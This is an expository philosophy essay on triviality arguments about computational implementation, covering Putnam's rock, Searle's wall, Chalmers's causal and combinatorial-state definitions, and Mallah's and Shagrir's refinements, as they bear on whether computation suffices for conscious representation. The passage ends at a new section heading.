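# Causal structure and temporal continuity as limits on what can implement a conscious representation

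## What a trivial implementation is, and why it threatens accounts of conscious representation

Computational functionalism is the view that consciousness depends on the computation a system carries out, not on the material the system is made of. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, call it a popular view. They add that its key term, "computational organization", has no precise agreed definition, but roughly covers physical processes that handle information in systematic ways. They use "consciousness" to mean phenomenal consciousness, such as what it is like to taste chocolate or feel a scraped knee. If computational functionalism is right, a system built from quite different materials could have a person's experiences by carrying out the right computation.

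A computation is abstract and a brain is a physical object, so the view needs an account of implementation, the relation between a physical system and the computation it carries out. On the simplest account, a system implements a computation whenever its states can be paired with the computation's states in the right order, but such a pairing exists for almost anything, including a rock. Philosophers and neuroscientists have proposed further conditions to exclude rocks, for instance that a system's parts must affect one another, or that its states must follow regularities over time. They disagree about which conditions work, and about whether a condition that excludes rocks might also exclude some conscious systems.

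### A machine with two states

A simple machine might have two states, 0 and 1, and two rules: from 0 go to 1, and from 1 go to 0. This is an abstract machine because it is defined only by its states and rules, not by physical properties such as metal or voltage. More specifically, it is a finite-state automaton, a machine with a finite list of undivided states and rules for moving between them. An engineer can build one by feeding the output of a NOT gate, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, back to its input. The circuit then runs 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. The sequence of states a system goes through on one actual run is its trace.

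The circuit contains voltages, not numerals, so we need a rule to connect it with the abstract machine, for example that a low voltage counts as 0 and a high voltage as 1. A rule that assigns an abstract state to each relevant physical state is called a mapping. It normally assigns many physical states to the same abstract state, since a wire can be at a low voltage in countless microscopic ways.

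The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010) compares a rock with a circuit whose sequence of states is 0101. As the rock warms in the morning sun, its temperature rises from T to T+1, T+2 and T+3. If we map T and T+2 to 0, and T+1 and T+3 to 1, the rock goes through the same sequence as the circuit.

The two systems differ in what they would have done in other circumstances. At any hour, a low voltage at the gate's input gives a high voltage at its output, but a rock at temperature T in the evening may well cool down. A counterfactual is a statement about what would happen if a system were in a different state or received a different input. The rock and the circuit share a trace, but different counterfactuals are true of them. The rock is a trivial implementation, meaning that it counts as carrying out the computation only because someone chose the mapping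 to fit.

This matters little for a NOT gate, but it matters more when the computation is supposed to amount to an experience. A representation is a state that stands for something, as the height of a mercury column stands for a temperature. A conscious representation presents something to a subject, so that having it is part of what an experience consists in. An example is the state a woman is in when she sees a red ball and it looks red and round to her. Computational functionalists hold that any system that implements a certain computation, no doubt a very complicated one, has this state. The philosopher David Chalmers has defended a general claim of this kind, the computational sufficiency thesis, which holds that the right computational structure is enough for having a mind and a wide range of mental properties. Shagrir's *Computation, implementation, cognition* targets this thesis.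 If such a thesis is true, whatever determines which computations a system implements also determines what it experiences.

### Why mappings are cheap

Curtis-Trudel, in *Computation in Context*, gives the simple mapping account an exact form. Let P be a physical system and M an abstract machine. P implements M just in case there is a way of grouping P's microscopic states into types, and a function f from those types to the states of M, such that:

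- whenever P is in a state p₁ with f(p₁) = m₁, and M has the rule m₁ → m₂,
- P goes into a state p₂ with f(p₂) = m₂.

The word "whenever" covers only the occasions that actually arise, and the definition allows any microscopic states to be grouped into a type.

Curtis-Trudel then derives unlimited pancomputationalism, the claim that every sufficiently sophisticated physical system implements every computational model. He relies on an empirical assumption and a standard technique from mathematical logic. The assumption is that in any stretch of time a physical system has at least denumerably many microscopic states (as many as there are whole numbers), so there are always enough to form as many types as M has states. The technique, called Push-Through, takes any one-to-one pairing f of the physical types with M's states and copies M's arrows across, so that type s₁ leads to type s₂ exactly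 when f(s₁) leads to f(s₂) in M. With these copied arrows, the physical types have the structure of M by construction.

A full proof also has to choose the grouping based on the states the rock actually passes through, because the definition concerns those states and copying the arrows alone does not ensure that the rock follows them. Hilary Putnam showed how to do this in 1988.

### Putnam's rock

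Putnam had sketched the mapping account in 1960. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), he drew a destructive conclusion from it, the theorem that "every ordinary open system is a realization of every abstract finite automaton" (quoted in Giunti 2017, *What is a physical realization*). An open system is one that its surroundings can affect, as they can any ordinary object. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, reproduces the central passage and reconstructs the proof as follows.

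At each instant from 12:00 to 12:07, a rock has a total state, a complete specification of its physical make-up (Putnam's term is "maximal state"). We can divide the seven minutes into one-minute intervals and define a set of states for each. The set s₁ contains all the total states the rock has from 12:00 up to but not including 12:01, s₂ contains those for the next minute, and so on to s₇. The rock then passes through s₁ to s₇ in order.

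Next we choose an automaton. Putnam uses one that alternates between two states, A and B, and must run ABABABA over seven steps. We define a physical state a as "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇" and a physical state b as "s₂ or s₄ or s₆", then map a to A and b to B. During the seven minutes the rock goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a, as the automaton's rules require.

Nothing in the procedure is special to this automaton. A machine that cycles through three states X, Y and Z needs only a different grouping of the same seven sets:

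| Minute beginning | 12:00 | 12:01 | 12:02 | 12:03 | 12:04 | 12:05 | 12:06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State of the rock | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ | s₅ | s₆ | s₇ |
| Two-state machine | A | B | A | B | A | B | A |
| Three-state machine | X | Y | Z | X | Y | Z | X |

The rock runs both machines at once. For a longer computation, one cuts the time more finely.

The proof depends on Putnam's Principle of Noncyclical Behavior, the assumption that an ordinary system is in different total states at different times. Without it the sets might overlap. If the rock were in exactly the same total state at 1.5 minutes and 2.5 minutes, that state would belong to both s₂ and s₃, hence to both b and a, and the mapping would assign it both B and A. Putnam defends the principle by arguing that every such system is exposed to electromagnetic and gravitational radiation from some natural clock, which leaves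 it slightly different from moment to moment. Chalmers accepts the principle. He allows that signals from several sources might cancel out and let a system return to an earlier state, but notes that the theorem would still hold for every system that never repeats a state, which is enough to make it a problem.

Chalmers thinks critics who complain that Putnam's states change their meaning over time have misread him. Each of the states a and b is a fixed set of total states, and the times only pick out the members. Putnam also argued that being in a causes the rock to go into b, so he did not think his result rested on mere succession. Chalmers disputes this causal claim because Putnam's argument for it relies on information about the rock's surroundings during the later interval, which the rock's earlier state does not determine. He also objects that the construction reproduces only a single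 trace of the automaton, not the automaton itself.

Suppose that seeing a red ball for one second takes a brain through a thousand states of the relevant automaton. If we divide one second of the rock's history into a thousand slices and group them to match those states, the rock has the same trace as the brain. Other groupings of the same slices give the traces for seeing a blue ball and for having a toothache.

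### A wall and a pail of water

John Searle (1990) reached a similar conclusion in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, an address to American philosophers in March 1990. He claimed that the wall behind him was at that moment implementing Wordstar, a word-processing program, because some pattern of molecule movements in the wall has the same formal structure as the program. He added that a big enough wall would implement any program, including whatever program the brain implements. Searle does not construct the mapping between wall and program, and Chalmers rightly calls the argument far less detailed than Putnam's. It is a weak proof that every wall runs Wordstar, but Searle's main interest was the claim that no physical fact makes anything a computer.

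Shagrir reports a predecessor to both cases, a 1970s argument that the literature attributes to Ian Hinckfuss. According to this argument, a bucket of water standing in the sun has the functional organization of a human agent if the water's states are sorted in a suitable way.

### The argument and the ways out of it

Applied to conscious representation, the triviality argument has three premises.

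1. There is a computation such that any system that implements it has the experience of seeing a red ball.
2. A system implements a computation whenever some mapping makes the system's successive states mirror the computation's transitions.
3. For an ordinary rock and this computation, there is such a mapping.

It follows that the rock sees a red ball. By the same reasoning, it has every other conscious representation that a computation suffices for, and so does everything else. Shagrir notes that the same problem arises for people, since a human brain would implement the organization of every possible mind, and its owner ought to have all of them at once.

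The conclusion would also leave a theory of conscious representation unable to explain anything. Curtis-Trudel observes that scientific explanation works by contrast. For example, healthy people grasp objects competently and people with certain injuries to the cortex do not, partly because the healthy visual system computes depth from the difference between the two eyes' images. If the injured system also implements that computation, as do rocks and pails of water, then the computation can't explain the difference in grasping. Similarly, a theory that ties the experience of depth to a computation couldn't explain why some systems have that experience and others don't.

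The conclusion implies what Chalmers calls an extreme form of panpsychism, the doctrine that mind is everywhere, so almost everyone rejects one of the premises instead.

Putnam takes his theorem to show that computational functionalism cannot be the foundation of a theory of mind, so he gives up the claim that computation suffices for a mind. Searle had rejected that claim in 1980 for a different reason, arguing that following formal rules is not enough to understand anything.

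One can also deny that the rock has the required mapping by building inputs and outputs into the computation. Putnam concedes that his proof does not extend directly to automata with physically specified inputs and outputs, since a rock has no eyes or hands. But as Shagrir explains, any object that does have the right inputs and outputs would still, by Putnam's reasoning, implement every internal process that could connect them. Its internal organization would then no longer distinguish it from anything else that behaves the same way. Functionalism would collapse into behaviourism, the view it was meant to improve on, which holds that to have a mental state is just to be disposed to behave in certain ways.

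Most replies reject the premise that a mapping is enough for implementation. *Does Every Physical System Compute?* reports that almost everyone who writes on the philosophy of computation regards unlimited pancomputationalism as very bad, because it trivializes the claim that physical systems compute. Chalmers still holds that the right computation is sufficient for a mind, but defines implementation more strictly. *Computational Implementation* (2016) does not define the relation, and treats physical realization as a basic concept that can be clarified without being reduced to others. That avoids the premise, but anyone who wants to know whether an unfamiliar system is conscious still has to ask how it differs from the rock.

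A rock implements a machine with one state and no changes, as Chalmers and Shagrir both accept. Replies to the triviality argument therefore need to show only that computations rich enough for experience are harder to implement, not that rocks implement nothing.

### Three places to put a constraint

There are many proposals for strengthening the mapping account. Curtis-Trudel lists counterfactual, causal, mechanistic, representational, information-theoretic, naturalness and pragmatic constraints, and judges that none is a clear winner. For the problem of conscious representation, it helps to sort them by whether they constrain the causal relations among a system's parts and states, the system's behaviour over time, or the mapping.

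A causal constraint requires each state of a system to bring about the next. The warming rock doesn't meet it, because the sun causes the change from temperature T to temperature T+1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore counts the rock as a spurious implementation on causal accounts. It does the same on dispositional accounts, since the rock has no tendency of its own to move from T to T+1. Chalmers also requires separate components of the computation to correspond to separate parts of the system.

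Constraints on behaviour over time concern the order, regularity or connection of a system's states, whatever produces them. Putnam's rock looks regular between 12:00 and 12:07, because a is followed by b every time. But at 12:08 the rock is in a total state it has never been in before, which the mapping assigns to neither a nor b. The rock looked regular only because its earlier states were sorted into a and b afterwards. Curtis-Trudel makes the general point that if any mapping is allowed, computational descriptions always fit the past but give no grounds for predicting the future. Other temporal constraints concern duration. Standard models of computation include the number of steps but not how long each step takes. Campero and colleagues cite Shiller's question of what a subject would feel if someone paused the computation for a thousand years midway through an experience.

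A constraint on the mapping limits which physical states may be grouped together, or which abstract states they may stand for. The obvious complaint about Putnam's a, that it is an arbitrary list of unrelated total states, appeals to such a constraint. Schiller, in *The Swapping Constraint*, also proposes a limit on the kinds of physical states that can implement computational states.

A system can have the right causal structure and still allow more than one mapping from its physical states to computational ones. Campero and colleagues' survey gives the example of a simple circuit with two inputs and one output, each at 0 or 5 volts. The output is at 5 volts only when both inputs are. If 5 volts stands for 1 and 0 volts for 0, the circuit is an AND gate, which gives 1 only when both inputs are 1. If the labels are swapped, it is an OR gate, which gives 1 when at least one input is 1. The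 circuit behaves reliably for all four combinations of inputs, which settles every counterfactual about its voltages but not which of the two functions it computes. If the content of an experience depended on whether the system computed AND or OR, causal structure alone would not fix that content.

### Why an observer cannot choose the mapping

An easy way to pick a mapping for an ordinary computer is to take the one people use. Curtis-Trudel takes this kind of approach. He accepts that everything implements everything under some labelling, but denies that this makes computation trivial. He borrows a comparison from the logician Gottlob Frege. A pile of playing cards is fifty-two if we count cards and one if we count packs, but this doesn't make counting trivial, because the context of the question settles what to count. Similarly, once a context has fixed a labelling, the claim that a given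 laptop runs one sorting program and not another is substantial.

This account is attractive for laptops, but it does not transfer to consciousness if consciousness is an objective matter. A man with a toothache has it regardless of whether anyone examines him or what they want to find out. Suppose that two observers with different interests label the states of one rock differently, and that only one labelling yields the computation for toothache. The rock would then be in pain for one observer and not for the other, but a subject cannot be in pain only relative to an observer. Chalmers applies the same requirement to anyone who would exclude Putnam's groupings of states as unnatural. If having a mind is an objective matter, the line between natural and unnatural states must be objective too, and he doubts that any objective line could exclude those groupings.

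Using an observer's purposes to choose the mapping also leads to a regress, because purposes belong to minds. If the observer's mind depended on someone choosing a mapping for her brain, that person's mind would depend on a further choice, and so on without end. Searle raises a related objection to computational theories of vision. The user of an ordinary computer interprets its states, but in the case of a brain, he asks, "who is the user?"

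Searle concludes that causal restrictions on implementation are no help, since a physical state counts as computational only relative to an interpretation. This objection does not seem to defeat every account of conscious representation, because he allows that one could discover in a brain a pattern of events with the same structure as a running program. A theorist can hold that experience depends on that pattern, or on the causal relations that produce it, and leave open whether it should be called "computation".

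Such a theorist may not bring in an outside interpreter to settle what the pattern represents. Campero and colleagues see a tension for theories of consciousness that rely on representations but want no user to interpret them. They cite the philosopher Rosa Cao, who argues that a representation always depends on some downstream user that puts it to a purpose. If that user may be another part of the same brain, the regress of interpreters does not start. Whether one part of a brain responds to the state of another is a question about causes, and the answer does not depend on anyone's interests.

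## Causal definitions of implementation: lawful transitions and interacting parts

Chalmers develops his stricter definition of implementation by repeatedly stating a condition, looking for a trivial implementation that satisfies it, and strengthening the condition. His companion paper, *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, explains why he needs a stricter definition. It claims that having a mind depends on patterns of causal organization, and that a computation specifies such a pattern. On this view, a system should count as implementing a computation only if its causes and effects are organized in the same way as the computation's rules.

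### Transitions that hold by law

The simple mapping account requires only that whenever a system is actually in a state a that maps to A, it then goes into a state b that maps to B. This is a material conditional, which is true as long as a never occurs without b. Chalmers instead requires a strong conditional: if the system were in state a, however it came to be there, it would go into state b. He compares this with the law of gravity, which holds for any two bodies with mass under any circumstances. A force that appeared only between 12:00 and 12:07 today, because of unusual surroundings, would not be a law.

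The strong conditional defeats two steps of Putnam's rock construction. Putnam infers that a leads to b because b followed a on this occasion. But the rock is open to outside influences, and Putnam needs that openness to guarantee that the rock never repeats a state. If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:03, the rock might have entered a total state that belongs to neither a nor b.

Putnam also maps only the automaton's states that occur during the run. An automaton consists of all its rules, including the ones it doesn't use in a given run. Suppose the machine that alternates between A and B also has the rules C → D and D → E. Nothing in the rock's seven minutes corresponds to C, D or E. We could assign C and D to physical states that the rock never enters, but we would have no reason to expect the first to lead to the second. The rock would still satisfy the rule C → D read as a material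 conditional, because that reading is false only if the rock enters C and doesn't go on to D, and the rock never enters C.

Chalmers's amended definition closes both gaps. A physical system implements an automaton without inputs, over some period, if there is a mapping f from its physical states onto the automaton's states such that:

- for every rule S → S′ of the automaton,
- if the system is in a physical state p with f(p) = S, this causes it to go into a physical state q with f(q) = S′.

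"Onto" means that every state of the automaton has at least one physical state assigned to it, and the "if" is a strong conditional.

Putnam had anticipated an objection based on the counterfactual that if the rock had not been in a, it would not have gone into b. On David Lewis's analysis, whether such a statement is true depends on which possible worlds most resemble ours, and Putnam complained that resemblance between worlds is vaguer than the notion it is supposed to clarify. Chalmers replies that his condition needs no ranking of worlds, since it covers all situations in which the system is in a, or perhaps most of them. That seems a fair answer, although "perhaps most" is still somewhat vague.

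A causal definition of implementation has to include rules the system never uses, because otherwise a single trace would be enough to count as an implementation. Some philosophers doubt that unused rules could affect what the system experiences.

### A clock and a dial

Lawfulness is an easy requirement to meet. Chalmers shows that a clock and a dial are enough. He defines a clock as any part of a system that reliably goes through a sequence of different states, whatever its surroundings do. A dial is any part with many possible states that stays in whichever one it is put in. He thinks most physical systems probably contain both. Radioactive decay might serve as a clock, and marks on a rock as a dial.

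We can take Putnam's alternating machine and add a third state that it never enters from the other two. The rules are A → B, B → A and C → A. Let [i, j] be the physical state in which the clock is at i and the dial is at j, and let the dial in fact be at 1. The mapping is:

| Clock reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial at 1 | A | B | A | B | A | … |
| Dial at 2 | C | A | B | A | B | … |

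So A corresponds to the long physical state "[1,1] or [3,1] or [5,1] … or [2,2] or [4,2] …", B to "[2,1] or [4,1] … or [3,2] or [5,2] …", and C to [1,2] alone. Each rule holds lawfully:

- A → B: from [1,1] the clock takes the system to [2,1], which maps to B, and from [2,2] it takes it to [3,2], which also maps to B. The same holds for every other A in the table.
- B → A: from [2,1] the system goes to [3,1], and from [3,2] to [4,2], both of which map to A, and so on along each row.
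- C → A: from [1,2] the system goes to [2,2], which maps to A.

C never occurs in the actual run, since the dial stays at 1. But if someone had set the dial to 2 at the start, the system would have begun in C and then moved to A, as the rule requires.

The proof for any other automaton without inputs goes the same way. Each state has exactly one successor, so the first entry of a row determines the rest. We start the first row with the automaton's initial state, and each later row with a state that has not yet appeared, until every state has appeared. An automaton with m states needs at most m rows.

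The last clock reading, at the right-hand edge of the table, has no successor. Chalmers solves this small problem by assuming a clock that never runs out, which he considers realistic enough for systems that change continuously.

A rock with a reliable clock and a movable pointer attached therefore implements the thousand-state automaton for seeing a red ball, if that automaton has no inputs.

Chalmers concludes that such automata are the wrong tool for describing minds. They consist of a few unbranching paths, each of which ends in a cycle and some of which may merge. A clock can reproduce any path, and a dial can reproduce the choice between paths. A person's life may also follow a single path, but at every point the person would have gone on differently if something else had happened to them.

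### Inputs and a record of them

An automaton with inputs has rules of the form (input, state) → (new state, output), so the same state may lead to B on input 0 and to C on input 1. To implement it, a physical system must satisfy a strong conditional for every pair of input and state. A clock and a dial no longer qualify, because the clock moves from 3 to 4 whatever input arrives. Grouping more physical states together doesn't help, because two different pairs of input and state often lead to the same physical state, which would then need two different labels.

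That last difficulty disappears if the system keeps a full record of its inputs. Chalmers defines an input memory as a part that goes into a different state for every possible sequence of inputs, for instance by keeping a separate mark for each one. He proves that any system with a dial and an input memory implements every finite-state automaton whose outputs depend on inputs in the same way. The mapping assigns to each sequence of inputs the state that the automaton would have reached after it. Each sequence produces a different physical state, so no physical state has to be mapped to two automaton states. Further dial positions cover any automaton states that the first tree of inputs never reaches.

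His example is a machine that prints 0 whatever it receives. Compare it with a machine that receives a number, tries every possible divisor, and prints 0 at each step and 0 at the end, whether or not the number is prime. From outside, the two are indistinguishable. Now give the zero-printer a dial and a strip of paper on which it marks its inputs, and feed it a 7 followed by blanks:

| Marks on the strip | Output | State of the primality tester under the mapping |
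|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | has received 7, will try 2 |
| 7, blank | 0 | 2 does not divide 7, will try 3 |
| 7, blank, blank | 0 | 3 does not divide 7, will try 4 |
| 7 and five blanks | 0 | no divisor found: 7 is prime |

If the input had been 9, the strip would have read "9, blank, blank" at the third step, and the mapping would have assigned it the state "3 divides 9: not prime". All the strong conditionals are true, yet the machine does no division; whoever drew up the mapping did the arithmetic. Chalmers finds this result counterintuitive but thinks that, for automata with undivided states, "we are stuck with it."

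Anyone who based minds on such automata would face the awkward result that two people who would behave alike in all circumstances would have the same mental states, provided that each carried a video camera to record inputs and a dial in a pocket. A giant lookup table, a tree that lists an output for every series of inputs, might also have those mental states. A finite table fails when its list ends, but Chalmers asks whether a human with a finite lifetime does any better. Even the result that an infinite table would be as conscious as a person troubles him.

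He adds a separate argument that needs no cameras or dials. By a standard theorem, any two finite-state automata with the same input-output behaviour implement a common, simpler automaton that also has that behaviour. The zero-printer and the primality tester, for example, both reduce to a one-state machine that always prints 0. If we also accept that any extra structure is irrelevant detail when a simpler automaton suffices for a system's behaviour, then any two systems that behave alike have the same mind. To avoid this conclusion, we must give up either the principle about irrelevant detail or the idea that undivided automata are the basis of cognition.

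One could require that a system's states be causally relevant to its output, but this would rule out the genuine primality tester as well as the strip of paper. The machine with the strip would print 0 without it, and the primality tester prints 0 whatever the result of its calculation. Chalmers leaves the idea open and instead examines what a definition omits by treating a system's states as undivided.

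### States made of parts

A brain's state consists of the states of billions of neurons, each of which affects some of the others. An undivided state has no parts that could correspond to these neurons and their interactions. Chalmers therefore introduces the combinatorial-state automaton, whose state is a list of components [S¹, S², …, Sⁿ]. Each component takes one of a finite number of values and has its own rule for computing its next value from the current values of the components and the inputs. Often a rule depends on only a few nearby components, as in a cellular automaton, where each cell in a grid updates according to its neighbours.

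Such an automaton has no more computing power than an undivided one, because we can always replace it with a machine that has one undivided state for each combination of values. It is much harder to implement, however. A physical system implements a combinatorial-state automaton if:

1. the system divides into distinct physical regions, one for each component;
2. a mapping assigns values of each component to states of that component's region, and there are similar mappings for the inputs and outputs;
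3. for every combination of component values and inputs, if the system were in physical states that map to that combination, this would cause it to go into states, and produce outputs, that map to the ones the rules require.

An automaton with ten two-valued components has 1,024 possible states, and a system that implements it must behave correctly from all of them. Each part has to respond correctly to the parts its rule depends on, whatever states the other parts are in.

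The requirement of distinct regions may look arbitrary, but without it the definition collapses. Consider an automaton with two components, each 0 or 1, in which each component takes the value that the other one had. So 01 becomes 10, 10 becomes 01, and 00 and 11 stay as they are. The corresponding undivided machine has four states, and a clock and a dial implement it as before:

| Clock reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | … |
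|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial at 1 | 01 | 10 | 01 | 10 | … |
| Dial at 2 | 00 | 00 | 00 | 00 | … |
| Dial at 3 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 | … |

We can now define "the first component is 1" as "the dial is at 1 and the clock reading is even, or the dial is at 3", and "the second component is 1" as "the dial is at 1 and the clock reading is odd, or the dial is at 3". Under these definitions the system has two components that swap values at every step. But both components are descriptions of the same clock and dial, and nothing passes between them. The same method turns any implementation of an undivided machine into an implementation of the corresponding machine with parts.

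The trick fails if each component needs its own region. Suppose we assign the clock to one component and the dial to the other. The dial never moves, so the component assigned to it keeps its value, but the rule requires both components to change when the automaton goes from 01 to 10.

A person who is blind, deaf and paralysed still has a mind but seems to have no inputs or outputs, which is awkward for a definition based on automata with inputs. Machines with parts also give Chalmers two ways to handle this case. He can move the inputs inward, since the person's visual cortex would respond if something stimulated it. He can also drop inputs altogether, since the parts of the person's brain still depend on one another in complex ways.

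Chalmers worries that distinct regions may be too strict a requirement. In a computer with virtual memory, a variable's value may be stored in different places at different times while a pointer keeps track of the address, so no fixed region corresponds to the variable. He suggests that such a computer implements a more complex automaton that includes the pointers, and that this automaton stands in a purely mathematical relation to the simpler one. Egan (2012) objects more broadly that the computational models cognitive scientists use typically don't satisfy Chalmers's notion of implementation. To explain why deviant implementations don't undermine those models, she would look at how a computation is used in exercising a cognitive capacity. This may work for explaining a capacity such as vision, but it is less clear how it would help with a theory that has to determine which systems have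 experiences.

### The false implementations that remain

The definition still lets in some systems that it shouldn't, and Chalmers himself constructs one for an automaton with three components. Giving each region a memory of its own is not enough to satisfy the definition. If the regions are in states a, b and c and the input is I, such a system goes into [aI, bI, cI], where aI is the string a with I added at the end. Changing b or c then has no effect on the first region's next state, but the automaton's rule will almost certainly require a different result.

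Letting every region copy everything does work. The system goes from [a, b, c] to [abcI, abcI, abcI], so each region holds the complete history of all three. However we recombine the regions' states, the next state of each region records exactly what came before, and a mapping can label it with whatever value the automaton requires. As with the strip of paper, the computation happens in the mapping, since the system only stores its history.

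The system grows quickly because each region's string triples in length at every step. After 100 steps, a string of length L has grown to 3¹⁰⁰L, about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times the original. More generally, if there are n components with k possible values each, every component must be able to take kⁿ values at the next step and k to the power n² at the one after, so the system grows by a factor of n at each step. An automaton complex enough for a mind would have far more than three components, and Chalmers estimates that a false implementation of it would fill the universe within a fraction of a second of the brain's life.

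He thinks this removes the threat in practice, because no physically possible system could implement a complex automaton in this way. But he still thinks the giant systems lack the right causal structure, meaning the pattern of which parts would change which others if they were set differently. He therefore acknowledges that his account is incomplete and needs a further causal condition. He suggests two candidates but doesn't spell out either. One is that a uniform causal mechanism should underlie each transition, rather than the long list of unrelated cases found in the false implementations. The other is some version of causal relevance.

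This gap matters more if the connection between computation and experience is logically necessary, because then a merely possible giant would also have a mind unless the definition excludes it. If the connection is only a law of nature, a system that the laws of nature forbid is irrelevant to it.

Brown (2012), in *Combinatorial-state automata and models of computation*, argues that finite combinatorial-state automata without inputs have trivial implementations much like the ones they were meant to avoid. A simple system comes close to being such an implementation. Three regions exchange their values once, so that each holds a copy of the whole starting state, and after that only a clock in each region changes. We then map each region's copy and clock reading to the value that the corresponding component of the automaton would have after that many steps. Under this mapping, the regions go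 through the right sequence from any starting combination, and they stop growing after the first exchange.

But suppose someone replaces the copy in the second region at the fifth tick. In the automaton, any component whose rule depends on the second one would respond at the next step. In the system of region copies, the other regions would continue unchanged. That system therefore counts as an implementation if the strong conditionals cover only different starting states, but not if they cover every combination of component states at every moment. Chalmers needs the second reading, and his demand that the parts be "independently variable" suggests that he adopts it. On that reading the region copies have to keep growing, so his argument from size applies again.

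Brown also objects that these automata are too powerful to be a model of computation in the usual sense. They can perform any computation in a single step, because a component's rule may be any function of the other components. This weakens the argument from size, since a false implementation that needs only one step does not run long enough for its size to explode.

### Independence as a limit on information

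Some ordinary objects satisfy the definition this way. Mallah's *Structure and Dynamics in Implementation of Computations* describes a weighing scale with N weights, each twice as heavy as the one before and each with its own spot on the scale. With eight weights from 1 to 128 grams, the scale can show any whole number from 0 to 255, and each reading corresponds to exactly one combination of weights. We let each weight stand for one binary digit and map the pointer to 1 if the eight digits form a prime number and to 0 otherwise. The weights and the pointer occupy different regions, and the right answer follows lawfully from all 256 combinations, so by the definition the scale tests numbers for primality.

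The presence of a weight may also stand for 1 in some places and for 0 in others. If absence stands for 1 in the places worth 16 and 1, and presence does so everywhere else, then the empty scale represents 00010001, which is seventeen, and the pointer's zero reading correctly indicates a prime. Physically, the scale only adds, so it is a system of modest size that satisfies the definition without having the structure the definition was supposed to capture. The example doesn't bring back the conscious rock, because a scale with eight weights is no candidate for a mind. Mallah notes that Chalmers had pointed out such gaps, citing both the 1996 paper and *The Varieties of Computation*, Chalmers's 2012 reply to his critics.

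Mallah also thinks spatial separation is the wrong kind of condition, because a definition of computation should not depend so closely on one physical quantity. In quantum mechanics without collapse, for instance, a computer might be in a superposition in which the positions of its parts overlap, and he finds it implausible that this would stop it from computing.

In place of separate regions he proposes two rules about information.

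- The physical state that maps to a component's present value, together with the system's dynamics, must not reveal the earlier values that determined it, except so far as the present value itself reveals them.
- The physical state that maps to one component must not reveal the present values of the other components.

The scale breaks the rule about earlier values. The abstract value 1 means only that the number was prime, but the pointer's position shows which number it was. The system whose regions copy everything and the clock with its dial break both rules. The rule about present values also prevents a single quantity from being counted as several. Without it, a variable that can take any whole number from 0 to 255 could count as eight separate binary digits, and a simple process that depends on the variable would then count as a complicated function of eight components.

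The two rules exclude too much if applied strictly. For example, in a grid of lamps with exactly one lit, an automaton could have two components, the lit lamp's column and its row. Both components depend on all the lamps, so the physical basis of each also determines the other. Yet the column and the row are plainly different aspects of the grid. Mallah allows this case because he ignores any information that a component is not sensitive to, and shuffling the rows would not change the column number.

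Another exception covers devices whose physical states retain slight traces of their past, such as a pointer whose exact position might depend a little on information that its digital value discards. Mallah lets us divide the positions into ranges, each of which maps to a single value, and treat every position within a range as the same. The scale still fails, because primes and non-primes alternate so often that knowing the range reveals nearly as much as knowing the exact reading.

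These rules are the most specific candidate so far for the condition that Chalmers left open, but they need several exceptions, which Mallah justifies by pointing to cases he thinks a definition should include. He gives no independent reason why a system's experience should depend on how much information its parts retain about one another.

### One set of voltages, two minds

A definition that excluded every false implementation might still leave a system with too many genuine ones. Shagrir accepts that very few physical systems implement an automaton complex enough for a mind, but he argues that a system that does could implement a second such automaton at the same time, with the same parts.

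His building blocks are electronic gates with three levels of voltage: low (under 2.5 volts), middle (2.5 to 5 volts) and high (over 5 volts). He describes three such gates, two of which, P and S, behave as follows:

| Inputs | Output of P | Output of S |
|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | low |
| low, high | middle | low |
| middle, middle | middle | middle |
| high, high | high | high |

If only high voltages count as 1, gates S and P both compute AND. If middle voltages also count as 1, S still computes AND, but P computes OR. A row of gates S-P-S-P then computes AND-AND-AND-AND on the first reading and AND-OR-AND-OR on the second. Each reading applies one threshold to the whole row, and the gates respond lawfully to all combinations of inputs. The construction doesn't rely on long lists of unrelated physical states. Shagrir thinks an engineer could in principle use such gates to build a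 system in which the same voltages implement both the automaton for a mind and another automaton with as many gates.

If both inputs to gate S are at 3 volts, the output is also at 3 volts. On one reading, the inputs and output are all 0, and on the other they are all 1. A system built from gates like S could therefore implement the same automaton twice at once, in two different states. If implementing the automaton is enough for experience, Shagrir says, the system might experience a wholly red ball and a wholly blue ball at the same moment. These experiences would belong to two subjects, neither of whom need be aware of the other.

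Mallah's rules do not seem to prevent this. Both readings divide the voltages into two unbroken ranges, which his exception for slight physical differences allows.

Chalmers is willing to accept that one physical system can have two minds. He had already considered a future computer that runs two complex AI programs at once, and he suggests ascribing mental properties to a system paired with an automaton rather than to the system alone. But two programs on one computer would ordinarily use different memory locations or run at different times, whereas the same voltages implement both of Shagrir's automata.

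In *Can a Brain Possess Two Minds?* (2012), Shagrir argues that the result raises problems about knowledge, undermines the assumption that the mental depends on the physical, and casts doubt on computation as a foundation for the science of the mind. The extra minds would be deluded and would have no effects of their own. Suppose the system controls an arm that moves only when it receives more than 5 volts. At 3 volts, the mind that belongs to the lower threshold may have decided to raise the arm, but the arm doesn't move.

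One could exclude the second mind by counting only the automaton whose outputs match what the body does, in this case how its arm moves. Shagrir replies that another system might have an arm that moves slowly at middle voltages and quickly at high ones, so that either threshold would match a way of describing its movements. Tying the automaton to particular physical movements would avoid the ambiguity, but it would also prevent a robot with metal arms from ever having the same mind as a human, a possibility that computational functionalists want to allow.

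The philosopher Matthias Scheutz proposed comparing automata with the most detailed one that captures a system's whole causal structure, relative to a given way of classifying its physical states. For Shagrir's gates, that automaton has three values. It entails both two-valued automata, so both still count as implemented. Shagrir considers it ad hoc to go further and stipulate that only the most detailed automaton has a mind, because a woman would then have no mind if some of her neurons turned out to have three stable levels instead of two.

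## Testing causal structure by intervention, and how free the mapping may be

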